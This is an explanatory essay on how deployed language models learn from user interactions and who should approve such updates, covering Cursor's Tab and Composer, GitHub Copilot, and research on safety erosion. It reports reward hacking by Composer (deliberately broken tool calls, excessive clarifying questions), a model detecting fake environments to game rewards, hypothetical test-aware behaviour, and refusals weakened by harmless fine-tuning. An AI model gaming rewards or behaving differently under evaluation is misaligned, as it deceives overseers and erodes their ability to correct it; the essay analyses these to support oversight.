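# Learning from deployment data: how deployed language models update on user interactions, and who should approve the updates

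## How a language model can change after release

Learning from deployment data means training a language model further on records of its own use. A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most developers fix the weights before release. As the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a chatbot after release that it did a good job does not change its weights. Users get the next version once the developer has trained and tested it, often months later.

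Meanwhile, people keep using the old version, which produces deployment data such as prompts, replies, accepted and rejected suggestions, ratings and follow-up complaints. Some developers now train on this data within hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a code editor company, releases a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours. Developers disagree about who, if anyone, should approve an update like this before users receive it.

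A programmer is writing code that reads dates from a file, and her coding assistant suggests a call to a date library that her team abandoned last year. She ignores the suggestion and types her own line. What the assistant suggests tomorrow depends on where, if anywhere, the system records that rejection.

### Text, adapters and weights

The easiest way to change a deployed model's behavior is to change the text it receives with each request, which leaves its weights unchanged. This text can include standing instructions from the developer, notes saved from earlier sessions, and documents that a search step fetches for that request (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). After the rejection, the software could save a line such as "in this project, read dates with the new library" and include it in later requests.

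In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much a model can gain this way. Their agent, a model that acts through software tools, served simulated bank customers. After each conversation, it wrote a short when–then rule into a memory store that it could search later. It tried each of 97 tasks four times. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent's success rate was 1.6 times its rate without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after a failure. The test conditions were favorable, since the same tasks were repeated and the feedback was never wrong. All three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

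Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, believes AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he also explains why some people disagree and think text is all a model will need. In their view, if a model could take in enough text at once, six months of experience in a job might fit into what it reads.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that engineers can train while the main model stays fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for amendments but badly for turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. The developer would pool the programmer's rejection with many others and train the adapter on all of them. The assistant would then become a little less likely to produce the old call, without any sentence about date libraries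 being stored.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared training an adapter with giving the model text to read. It tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 100 scenarios where another model tried to persuade it to break its instructions. The untrained model resisted 27.2% of the time. It resisted 24.1% of the time when given examples from earlier scenarios, and 75.2% with an adapter trained by the best method. The comparison covered one simulated task and did not test the distilled rules that Tablan and colleagues used, so it does not show whether adapters generally work better than notes.

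A developer can also adjust the main weights, all of them at once. Any skill or habit of the model may then shift.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper by the CLE Team, has a compact notation for these options. Write θ for the weights, s for whatever the system saves outside them, and e for a batch of experience. An update is then a rule U that turns the old state into a new one:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

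Saving a note changes s and leaves θ alone. Training changes θ.

Where a lesson is stored matters most when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the team goes back to the old library. If the lesson is in a note, someone can delete it, but the weights contain no separate entry to delete. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says that models "do not store text like a database". Training changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, those weights also affect other behaviour, and later updates have changed them again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) likens the repair to brain surgery and adds that nobody knows how to do it reliably. A developer can return to an older checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which loses everything the model has learned since, or train again without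 the record that taught the lesson, which takes time and money. An adapter is easier to remove, because engineers can detach it and get the original model back, but this removes all the lessons in it.

This difference already appears in privacy policies. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days and does not use it for future training. But the chat remains part of any model already trained on it.

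The memory system that Tablan and colleagues used merges notes that repeat one another and derives general rules from groups of related notes. If a bad note has already contributed to a rule, its influence could remain after the note is deleted.

### The update loop

To update a model's weights, a developer records interactions with users, scores them, trains the model on them, tests the new version, releases it, monitors it and, if necessary, rolls it back. Repeating this process on data that arrives while the model is in use is called online learning. Continual learning is the broader aim of learning new things from a stream of data without starting from scratch or losing old skills.

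Updating a deployed model on user interactions starts with recording them. GitHub's *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* lists what its coding assistant may record for training from 24 April 2026 onward, including the suggestions that users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names, comments and ratings. This applies to users on individual plans unless they opt out. Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. The coding plugin in RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. It would therefore record the same rejection for a programmer who dislikes the suggestion and one who has left the desk.

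Next, software turns the record into a reward signal, the score that tells training which outputs to make more likely. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version for Cursor's autocomplete model: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

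0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15. Training on this score therefore favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing when it is below. The developer sets this threshold by choosing the rewards, and rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move it to 50%. The programmer's rejection is recorded as −0.25, which doesn't show whether she objected to the library or only to a variable name.

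A score can also come from a model rather than from reactions. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a grader, a large reasoning model that judges each suggested edit against written criteria.

Training then adjusts the weights. Jain describes a method called policy gradient. For each recorded suggestion, the software calculates which small change to the weights would have made that suggestion more likely, then multiplies the change by the reward. The direction of the update is the average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s), where s is the state of the user's code (not the saved notes, as in the earlier formula), a is the suggestion, π is the probability that the model gives it, and R is the reward. A negative reward reverses the change, so the −0.25 makes the model less likely to suggest the old library call. One rejection has almost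 no effect, because the training step averages over a large batch.

The formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning data from the version of the model now being trained. If the model has been updated since it made the date suggestion, her rejection is off-policy, because she was reacting to a slightly different model. To get fresh data, the developer has to release the new version and see how users respond, which is a technical reason to release updates often. Fallah and colleagues found that some older interactions can still be reused. With one training algorithm, results improved as they raised the maximum age of the data to 25 updates, but training became unstable when they raised it to 50.

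Before releasing the new checkpoint, the developer runs it on a fixed set of tasks and compares its scores with those of the version in service. For the coding assistant, a sensible test would be whether it still writes working code in languages that hardly appeared in the latest batch. If the checkpoint passes, the developer loads it onto the servers, sometimes for a small share of users first, to compare the two versions on live traffic (an A/B test).

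Developers monitor a model to find problems that the tests missed. Jackson and colleagues changed Composer's reward after noticing that it was making fewer and fewer edits. Part of the original reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking the user a clarifying question instead of editing.

A rollback puts an earlier checkpoint back into service. It works only if someone has kept that checkpoint and noticed the fault in the newer version. Code that the faulty version wrote stays in people's projects after the rollback, and that version's interactions stay in the training log until someone removes them.

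### Who or what approves an update

At GitHub, people operate the gate, which is the check an update must pass before users receive it. The company trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. It tests candidates on prepared cases, and then engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them daily. The most promising ones handle a small percentage of real requests before the team decides what to ship. Over one summer, the team tested nearly thirty candidates and found none strong enough to replace the model in service. With this process, a programmer's rejection of a suggested edit might influence a model that is never released.

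Approval can also be automatic. A script compares the new checkpoint's scores with limits that someone set beforehand and releases the checkpoint if they meet those limits. Cursor's loop may work this way. Jackson and colleagues write that they run their tests and deploy the checkpoint "if the results are good", but they do not say whether this decision is automated.

An update can also go live without a gate. The research prototype of Fallah and colleagues loads each retrained adapter straight into the running model, and their published procedure includes no test before that step. Transformer describes a more radical design, Google's Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights in real time whenever it receives surprising input, while the core model stays frozen. An assistant built this way could drop the old date library within the same session. Nobody can inspect the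 update first, because it happens during the conversation. Whether the change lasts into later sessions depends on the design.

A human-gated update goes live only after a person decides to release it. Every other update is automatic, whether or not it has passed a test. The same distinction applies to stored notes. In the system of Tablan and colleagues, automatic filters reject malicious or low-value notes, and no person reviews the notes. The agent cannot save anything until the conversation has ended and it has received feedback. This delay is meant to keep mistakes the agent is confident about out of the store.

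"Human review" can mean that people review the training data, the reward, the test results or the release decision. Only the last requires a person to approve an update before it ships, so a company could have people do all the rest and its updates would still be automatic. GitHub involves people in all four. It curated editing sessions from volunteers, and it keeps revising the grader's criteria after looking at what the model produces. Its engineers report on candidates they have tried, and its team chooses what ships. In the date example, each reviewer would see something different. Someone reading the log might notice that only one team has given up the old library, and discard the record. Someone reviewing the reward would ask whether −0.25 is the right penalty. Someone reviewing test results would see averages, which don't reveal a single rejection, and the person who approves the release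 may see only those averages.

### Ways an update can go wrong

Drift is a gradual, unintended change in a model's behaviour across updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users occasionally push back when it refuses a request, many of them for honest reasons. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying users, it refuses a little less after each update. The Initiative uses this thought experiment to argue that safety evaluations go out of date.

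Poisoning is damage to a model through bad training data. It can be deliberate, as when a group of accounts accepts only insecure code to damage the model, or accidental, as when many beginners accept the same faulty line.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Cursor at first discarded every example in which its model Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. They then began scoring invalid commands as failures.

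Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of old skills when a model trains on new ones. An assistant that spends weeks training on Python might get worse at Fortran. Researchers described the problem in small networks in 1989, and *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the central difficulty for language models. It happens because new training changes weights that old abilities depend on, which is also why a lesson is hard to delete. To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old data into the new, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or freeze the main model and train added modules. These remedies have drawbacks. Mixing in old data, for example, requires keeping it, which is awkward when it consists of users' private code. A model can also lose its learned refusals of harmful requests, because they depend on the same weights.

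Developers disagree about how updates should be approved, depending on how far they accept these risks. Supporters of automatic updating think an update should go live as soon as it passes its tests, because users' reactions are the best evidence of what helps them and that evidence becomes outdated. Supporters of human review think a person should decide on every release, because tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for and somebody has to answer for the result. Supporters of limits approved in advance think people should decide beforehand what may change, by how much and under which tests. Updates within those limits would go live automatically, and a person would decide on the rest.

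## The case for automatic updating

Supporters of automatic updating start with a weakness in how coding models learn before release. A developer builds simulated coding tasks, has the model attempt each one many times, and rewards the attempts that work. Jackson and colleagues say this has gone very well, partly because a computer is easy to simulate, but the person using it is harder to simulate. A developer can have another language model play the user, but then that model's mistakes about people become part of the training. Learning from real users avoids those mistakes.

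Real requests look different from test questions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public coding benchmarks with CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions. The median CursorBench request is shorter (390 characters, versus 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks), but the median solution changes more code (181 lines, versus 7 to 10). In one example, an engineer complains in a sentence that a job reports failure after it has succeeded, points to the code and the logs, and asks for a fix. The cause is a bug in a build tool.

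These figures don't show how much Cursor's simulated tasks differ from real use, since the company builds them to resemble real sessions. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, thinks a gap remains. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he says the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

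Supporters also argue that frequent releases make training more stable. Rewards from live use are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to detect any progress. Data from an older version of the model would make progress harder to detect and raise the risk of training a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A person could approve every release without making the data stale, though. Version A's users produce data, training on that data produces version B, and B waits for a reviewer. Once B is live, its users produce the data for the next step. But waiting for review slows the developer down. A two-hour loop allows twelve steps a day, while a daily review allows one. To make up the lost steps, the developer would have to train several times between reviews, and the data would then be stale.

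Speed matters most when something is wrong with the deployed version. In April 2025 GitHub released a version of its next-edit model that showed suggestions 17.9% more often than the previous one. Developers complained of too many suggestions, and the May version cut the rate by 18.8%. The next version came in November. An automatic update system would have started training the April version on developers' rejections the day it was released.

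### Cursor Tab

In September 2025, Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, was handling over 400 million requests a day, and Jain and his colleagues wanted it to make fewer suggestions that users would reject. One option was a filter like the one Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation on 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor decided instead to train Tab itself not to make suggestions that users would probably reject.

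Jain's example rewards put the threshold for showing a suggestion at a 25% chance of acceptance. For any reward a for an accepted suggestion and any penalty b for a rejected one, showing a suggestion with chance p of acceptance pays only when

p > b / (a + b)

With his values of 0.75 and 0.25, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

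Nobody gives the model p. Training has to work from reactions alone, and a small case shows how the policy gradient manages this. Suppose that in some situation the model shows its suggestion a fraction q of the time and otherwise shows nothing. Its average reward is

J(q) = q(p − 0.25)

The slope of J as q increases is p − 0.25, so showing the suggestion more often raises the reward when p is above 0.25 and lowers it when p is below. The software can't observe p directly, but it can estimate p − 0.25 from the average reward on the suggestions users saw, and so decide whether to raise or lower q. The policy gradient estimates the direction to move every weight in the model at once.

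Jain doesn't discuss one weakness of this method. Showing nothing earns 0 whatever the user would have thought of the suggestion. If q falls almost to zero in some situation, the model gets almost no further evidence about that situation, even if programmers would now welcome the help. The method therefore needs some random variation in what the model does, so users will see some suggestions they don't want.

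Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. If the 400 million daily requests arrive evenly, a bad version would handle roughly 25 to 33 million of them before the next version could correct it. Jain describes no test between training and release, although Cursor may well run one.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Jain doesn't publish the actual accept rate, but if the old model's had been 30%, users would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject about 49. The gain is fewer interruptions, which was Cursor's goal.

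GitHub reported similar changes in 2025 for its competing feature, where people decided on every release. The last column below is the product of the other two, assuming both are relative changes at equal traffic.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September (Jain) | −21% | +28% | about +1% |
| Copilot, April (GitHub) | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
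| Copilot, May (GitHub) | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| Copilot, November (GitHub) | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

Each company compared its new model with its own previous one, and they may count suggestions differently, so the table is not a basis for ranking them. It does show that a team can achieve this sort of improvement with a person approving updates. An automatic loop might achieve it sooner, but Jain doesn't say how many updates or weeks the new Tab model took.

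### Composer

Composer does bigger jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project while the user supervises. Cursor updates Composer in five-hour cycles of what it calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning, or training on rewards). In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from use of the current version. It then adjusts all the weights and runs its tests, including CursorBench, before releasing the new version.

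Jackson and colleagues report that, in A/B tests on Composer 1.5, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency (the delay before users get a result) fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it published them without sample sizes, starting values or margins of error. It is also unclear whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. An edit can also stay in place because nobody has looked at it again.

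Taken at face value, these numbers suggest only that training on live use improved the model. Cursor didn't compare the same loop with and without a reviewer, so the numbers can't show that releasing updates without a person's approval improved it. Cursor also doesn't say whether a person signs off on each checkpoint. If someone does, Composer isn't an example of automatic updating in the strict sense.

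Live training is also a small part of how Composer learns, and most of its reinforcement learning takes place in simulation. Cassano calls the live version "pretty inefficient" because many of the processors sit idle while the company waits for users. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure to Cursor, gives another reason. In simulation, the model can make 16 or 128 attempts at one task, and the software can compare them to see what worked, but with a real user it gets only one attempt. A failed live attempt also gives a customer bad code instead of just wasting computing time, so the model has to be good before live training begins. Dzhulgakov describes the live stage as the cherry on top, which would be consistent with gains of two or three percent.

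The five-hour cycle may get longer. Users now react to Composer's edits within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since users would be judging finished work. Cassano expects the time between updates to grow for the same reason. A day of human review is a long delay when the loop takes five hours. If the loop takes days, the delay matters much less, and this part of the case for automation gets weaker.

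### Reward hacks as bug reports

In both of Composer's documented reward hacks, the model could score zero on tasks where a proper attempt would probably have scored below zero. Composer got this option by accident, unlike Tab, which is designed to be able to show nothing.

In the first hack, Composer deliberately issued broken tool calls (invalid commands) on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarding those examples had the same effect under the policy gradient as giving them a reward of 0, though it probably looked like harmless data cleaning. If Composer succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a hard task, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure (illustrative numbers, not Cursor's), a proper attempt earns −0.6 on average and a broken call earns 0. Training then makes proper attempts less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so broken calls become a growing share of what the model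 does. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found this, but they then counted broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would now earn −1, so attempting the task would be the better choice again.

The second hack, asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, was harder to deal with because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many questions, so the share of responses containing edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised, but it hasn't published the new formula.

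Jackson and colleagues admit that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or computes rewards. But they think it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve its training.

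This is true only of hacks that somebody notices. A programmer who gets one sensible-sounding question from Composer has nothing to report. The fault was how often Composer asked questions across all users, and it became visible because someone at Cursor was tracking the edit rate. Other hacks might not show up in any metric. Suppose Composer learned to write code that runs well on the first day but leaves out a security check. Users would keep the code and send no complaints, and both would count in Composer's favour.

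Monitoring also catches hacks in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how staff noticed during simulated training that the model had begun leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and that at times it used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. They sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviour. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and warned that this had made the model more prone to reward hacking. The company said it used AI agents as monitoring tools to find and diagnose the problems. Live use adds another chance to catch a hack, because users may object to it, but they have to experience the hack first.

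The two cases also limit the claim that automatic updating corrects faults within hours. It can when the reward already penalises the fault, as with a suggestion that many people reject. In both of Composer's hacks the reward itself was at fault, and another five-hour cycle with the same reward would have made the behaviour more common. People had to decide that something was wrong, trace the problem to the reward and rewrite the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long that took in either case.

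### Learning on the job

Patel makes a broader argument for learning from deployment, based more on what models fail to learn today than on how quickly they improve. AI companies train their models mostly on tasks that software can check. Patel thinks training tasks also have to be repeatable. A thousand copies of a model can work on the same programming problem from the same starting point, but they can't all fight the same court case or run the same election campaign, and the outcome of either may take months or years.

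The information a model needs for work like this emerges only when people use it on the job. They reveal how their organisation runs, what they want from the model and which mistakes it tends to make there. Patel estimates that an AI company uses 30 to 50% of its computing power to serve users, and says that this currently does little to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has done endless case studies but never an internship. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, on a similar belief. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue for agents that keep learning from their own experience.

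Patel somewhat overstates the waste. GitHub and Anthropic both train later models on some customers' interactions, so part of the data reaches the weights, though slowly.

A more serious objection, which he reports himself, is that a model able to read enough text at once wouldn't need new weights. Developers have found many ways to increase how much a model can read at once, and people who hold this view expect that to continue.

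Patel doesn't believe that a model's working memory can serve as a long career's worth of experience, because it grows too fast. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it reads in a session. Its weights hold about 0.075 bits for each token of its training data, some 35 million times less. He also thinks compression helps people understand things, because they keep the lesson and drop the detail. But he lists several techniques that shrink the working memory, so his reply depends partly on how much they can shrink it.

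The blogger thezvi takes a middle position in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to an earlier essay by Patel. He agrees that memory and adapters don't allow radical changes, but thinks they can learn users' preferences and that a developer can fine-tune the whole system from time to time. If that is enough, there is less need to hurry, and a person could review each of the occasional larger updates.

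Patel himself raises the hardest problem for his case, which is that each training example changes the weights only a little, so a model needs a great many examples of the same thing. He says that every online-learning product shipped so far has had to teach one lesson from millions of users. Tab learns which edits people accept, but not how a particular company organises its code or whom to ask before changing the billing system. The best evidence for automatic updating therefore comes from a kind of learning that Patel considers too narrow.

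Patel suggests closing this gap with on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as a teacher. Training then adjusts the same model, without the session, until it makes the same predictions on real problems. This needs no outside score, and the model learns from each word of an answer instead of from one score at the end. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model would absorb what the AI had learned.

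In that picture, a person approves the week's work, but nobody approves the changes training then makes to the weights, which other users may share. Patel gives strong reasons to learn from deployment, but they leave open whether a developer should check the result first. Updating the model on its experience once a month, after a review, would address most of his complaint.

### Which products update on live use

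S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) notes a common perception that generative AI applications learn on the job. There is no public evidence that the best-known chatbots do this by changing their weights, and by December 2026 no frontier laboratory had documented a general-purpose model that continuously updates its weights on live use. Jain wrote in 2025 that most providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months, and Patel was still complaining about this in June 2026. A company could, however, update a model continuously without announcing it.

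Tab and Composer are the clearest documented cases, and both come from one company, Cursor. Cursor may be moving closer to the frontier laboratories. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, planned to buy Cursor, and that the two were already training a much larger model together. The newspaper gave no indication that the new model will learn from live use.

A start-up, Trajectory, sells a similar loop to other businesses. Inc. Russia reports that a client takes an open model, connects Trajectory's platform to its own software and collects data on how well the model does. The platform then retrains the model automatically. Trajectory's customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use the platform to teach models about contract analysis and company valuation. This is closer to the job-specific learning Patel wants than anything Cursor has released. But a retrained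 model doesn't have to be released automatically, and Trajectory's founders say their approach is safer than unsupervised self-improvement because it keeps people in control of the process. Inc. Russia gives no results and doesn't say who approves a client's new version.

Research from Google also supports automatic updating. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" method from Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research. The model holds new information in short-term components while it is in use. During a scheduled offline phase, it stops taking input, moves that information into previously unused parameters, and then trains on examples it generates by mixing knowledge from different fields. In one test, the model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones,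 while ordinary fine-tuning caused it to forget them. Google hasn't announced a product that uses the method. If it does, the offline phase would be a natural time to check the update, because the model isn't serving users then.

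## The case for human review before every update

Safety testers need a model that stays the same between testing and release, and an offline phase like the one in Google's method would give them that. Fazl Barez explains why this matters in the January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Barez starts with how a government institute tests a model today. The developer gives the institute a model, M, and the institute tests it and reports on what it can do and what risks it poses. The developer then releases M. The report is useful because people use the same model the institute tested. If M learns from its users, they will soon be talking to M′, then M″, and the report will describe a model they no longer use. Barez says such an evaluation has a half-life, though nobody has measured how long it is.

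An evaluation report becomes outdated only if an update changes something the report covers. A version with different weights might still refuse exactly the same requests. The case for human review before every update therefore depends on how much ordinary updates change the behaviour that evaluators care about.

Human review keeps M fixed. The developer freezes a candidate and tests it, and a person reads the results before anyone uses it. Barez doesn't call for a person to approve every update, so supporters of human review are extending his argument.

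### Three ways an evaluation can go out of date

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. It then learns from users for six months.

Another risk is capability drift. In a hypothetical case, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it could get better at exploiting them. In ordinary training, training on one skill can improve another. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, including Barez, cites evidence that adding code to a model's training data improves its reasoning in plain language. It describes similar side effects as plausible in models that update their weights during use.

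CodeBot's refusals may also weaken, because users who push back usually have honest reasons. The evidence for this risk is better. Researchers have repeatedly weakened models' refusals by training them on harmless data, although not in a live product that learns from its users. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) comes close to Barez's scenario. It trains a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, and examines the conditions under which the change spreads to harmful requests.

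Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise testers by their formal wording and systematic probing, and behave more cautiously with them than with everyone else. Barez raises this only as a possibility. Cassano says Cursor's model can sometimes detect a fake environment, which suggests that the ability exists, but he was describing simulated training. Nobody has shown that learning from users makes a model behave better under test. If it did, a human reviewer who relied on formal tests would be misled too. An engineer who uses the candidate for a day's work, as GitHub's engineers do, looks more like an ordinary user.

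### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Refusals depend on weights that later updates also change, so even training on harmless data can weaken them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model, on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After one pass through the Alpaca data, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

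Newer small models are no more robust. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on as few as 100 Alpaca examples, which took only 25 training steps when they adjusted all the weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
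| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

After the 100 examples, the fully retrained Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. The model would have passed a release check that tested only knowledge and allowed a five-point drop.

Adapters helped a great deal at first, but Llama's adapter lost much of its advantage as the data grew. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that training adapters on school maths problems substantially reduced safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

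Guo, Chen and colleagues think the damage occurs late in the model's computation, where recognition of a harmful request is turned into a refusal. They took a version of Llama with extra safety training and compared its layers before and after retraining on the harmless examples. The retrained model still built up a signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the retrained one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. If they are right, the retrained model can still recognise harmful requests, which would explain why repair takes so few examples. After the 100-example training, ten examples of safe behaviour brought unsafe answers back to 0%.

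Checking the training data would not have prevented this. Guo, Chen and colleagues also picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training. Unsafe answers still reached 52.7% after training on these, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A reviewer would have found nothing to remove from them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the loss of alignment is "a structural property of fine-tuning itself".

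Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why harmless training ends up affecting safety. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the damage to a safety behaviour is roughly

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F records how sensitive that behaviour is to a change in each direction. A few directions matter a great deal and most hardly matter. Training on maths might begin by moving the weights only in directions that are safe to change. But the direction of training itself changes as the weights move, and it can bend towards the sensitive ones. Under the theory's conditions, the distance moved in sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, t². Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. On that scaling, twice as much training does 16 times as much damage, and a few harmless-looking updates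 say little about the next ones.

The theory assumes a model that starts out perfectly aligned, and the t⁴ result covers only early training. Most of the experiments used small models, and all of them trained on prepared examples, whereas Tab and Composer learn from users' reactions. Although the experiments don't show that either product is losing its refusals, they do show that a developer can't conclude an update is safe just because the data looked harmless.

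Users are unlikely to report this fault. Someone who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to complain.

The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) attributes the problem to the order in which a model learns. At present, the developer does its safety work last before release, using data it chooses. When a model learns during deployment, its most recent lessons come from the tasks it performs. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time.

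### Would automatic re-testing be enough?

A developer could rerun the evaluation on every checkpoint. Cursor already tests each new version of Composer before release, and that version stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Even a simple automated test of refusals would have caught the jump from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama.

Software could also repair lost refusals, which Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat as a form of forgetting in *Unforgotten Safety*. Their most successful method stores the original model's responses to harmful prompts and penalises the model for departing from them during later training. Across three tasks and three families of small models, the methods they adapted from continual learning left models safer than ordinary fine-tuning did. Adding safety examples to the training data may achieve less. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 of them into the Alpaca data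 used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of worst-grade replies was 21.8% instead of 31.8%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

Barez objects that the model also learns from constant testing, so it may learn to pass tests instead of to be safe. This is a serious problem for a system that learns from every conversation, but a developer using a checkpoint loop can avoid it more easily by keeping test conversations out of the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose switching learning off during tests. Even so, if staff keep adjusting the training until a candidate passes the same tests, passing gradually becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe.

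Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update is ideal, but consider it infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user. Composer has one shared version at a time, so Cursor can test it. A company with a separate adapter for each of a million customers would have a million models to test, and it couldn't have people review them all either.

Some tests also need people. Experts probe a model with increasingly sophisticated requests to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and they can't repeat that every five hours. Automatic re-testing would update the parts of the report that software can check, but the expert findings would become increasingly out of date.

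### What a person adds

A reviewer can notice a fault that nobody wrote a test for. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often because its developer had rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. Few people would think to test for that, but someone who chatted with the model for an afternoon might well notice it. The developer also has to act on what reviewers notice. OpenAI released its overly flattering update of April 2025 even though some testers felt that something was off about it.

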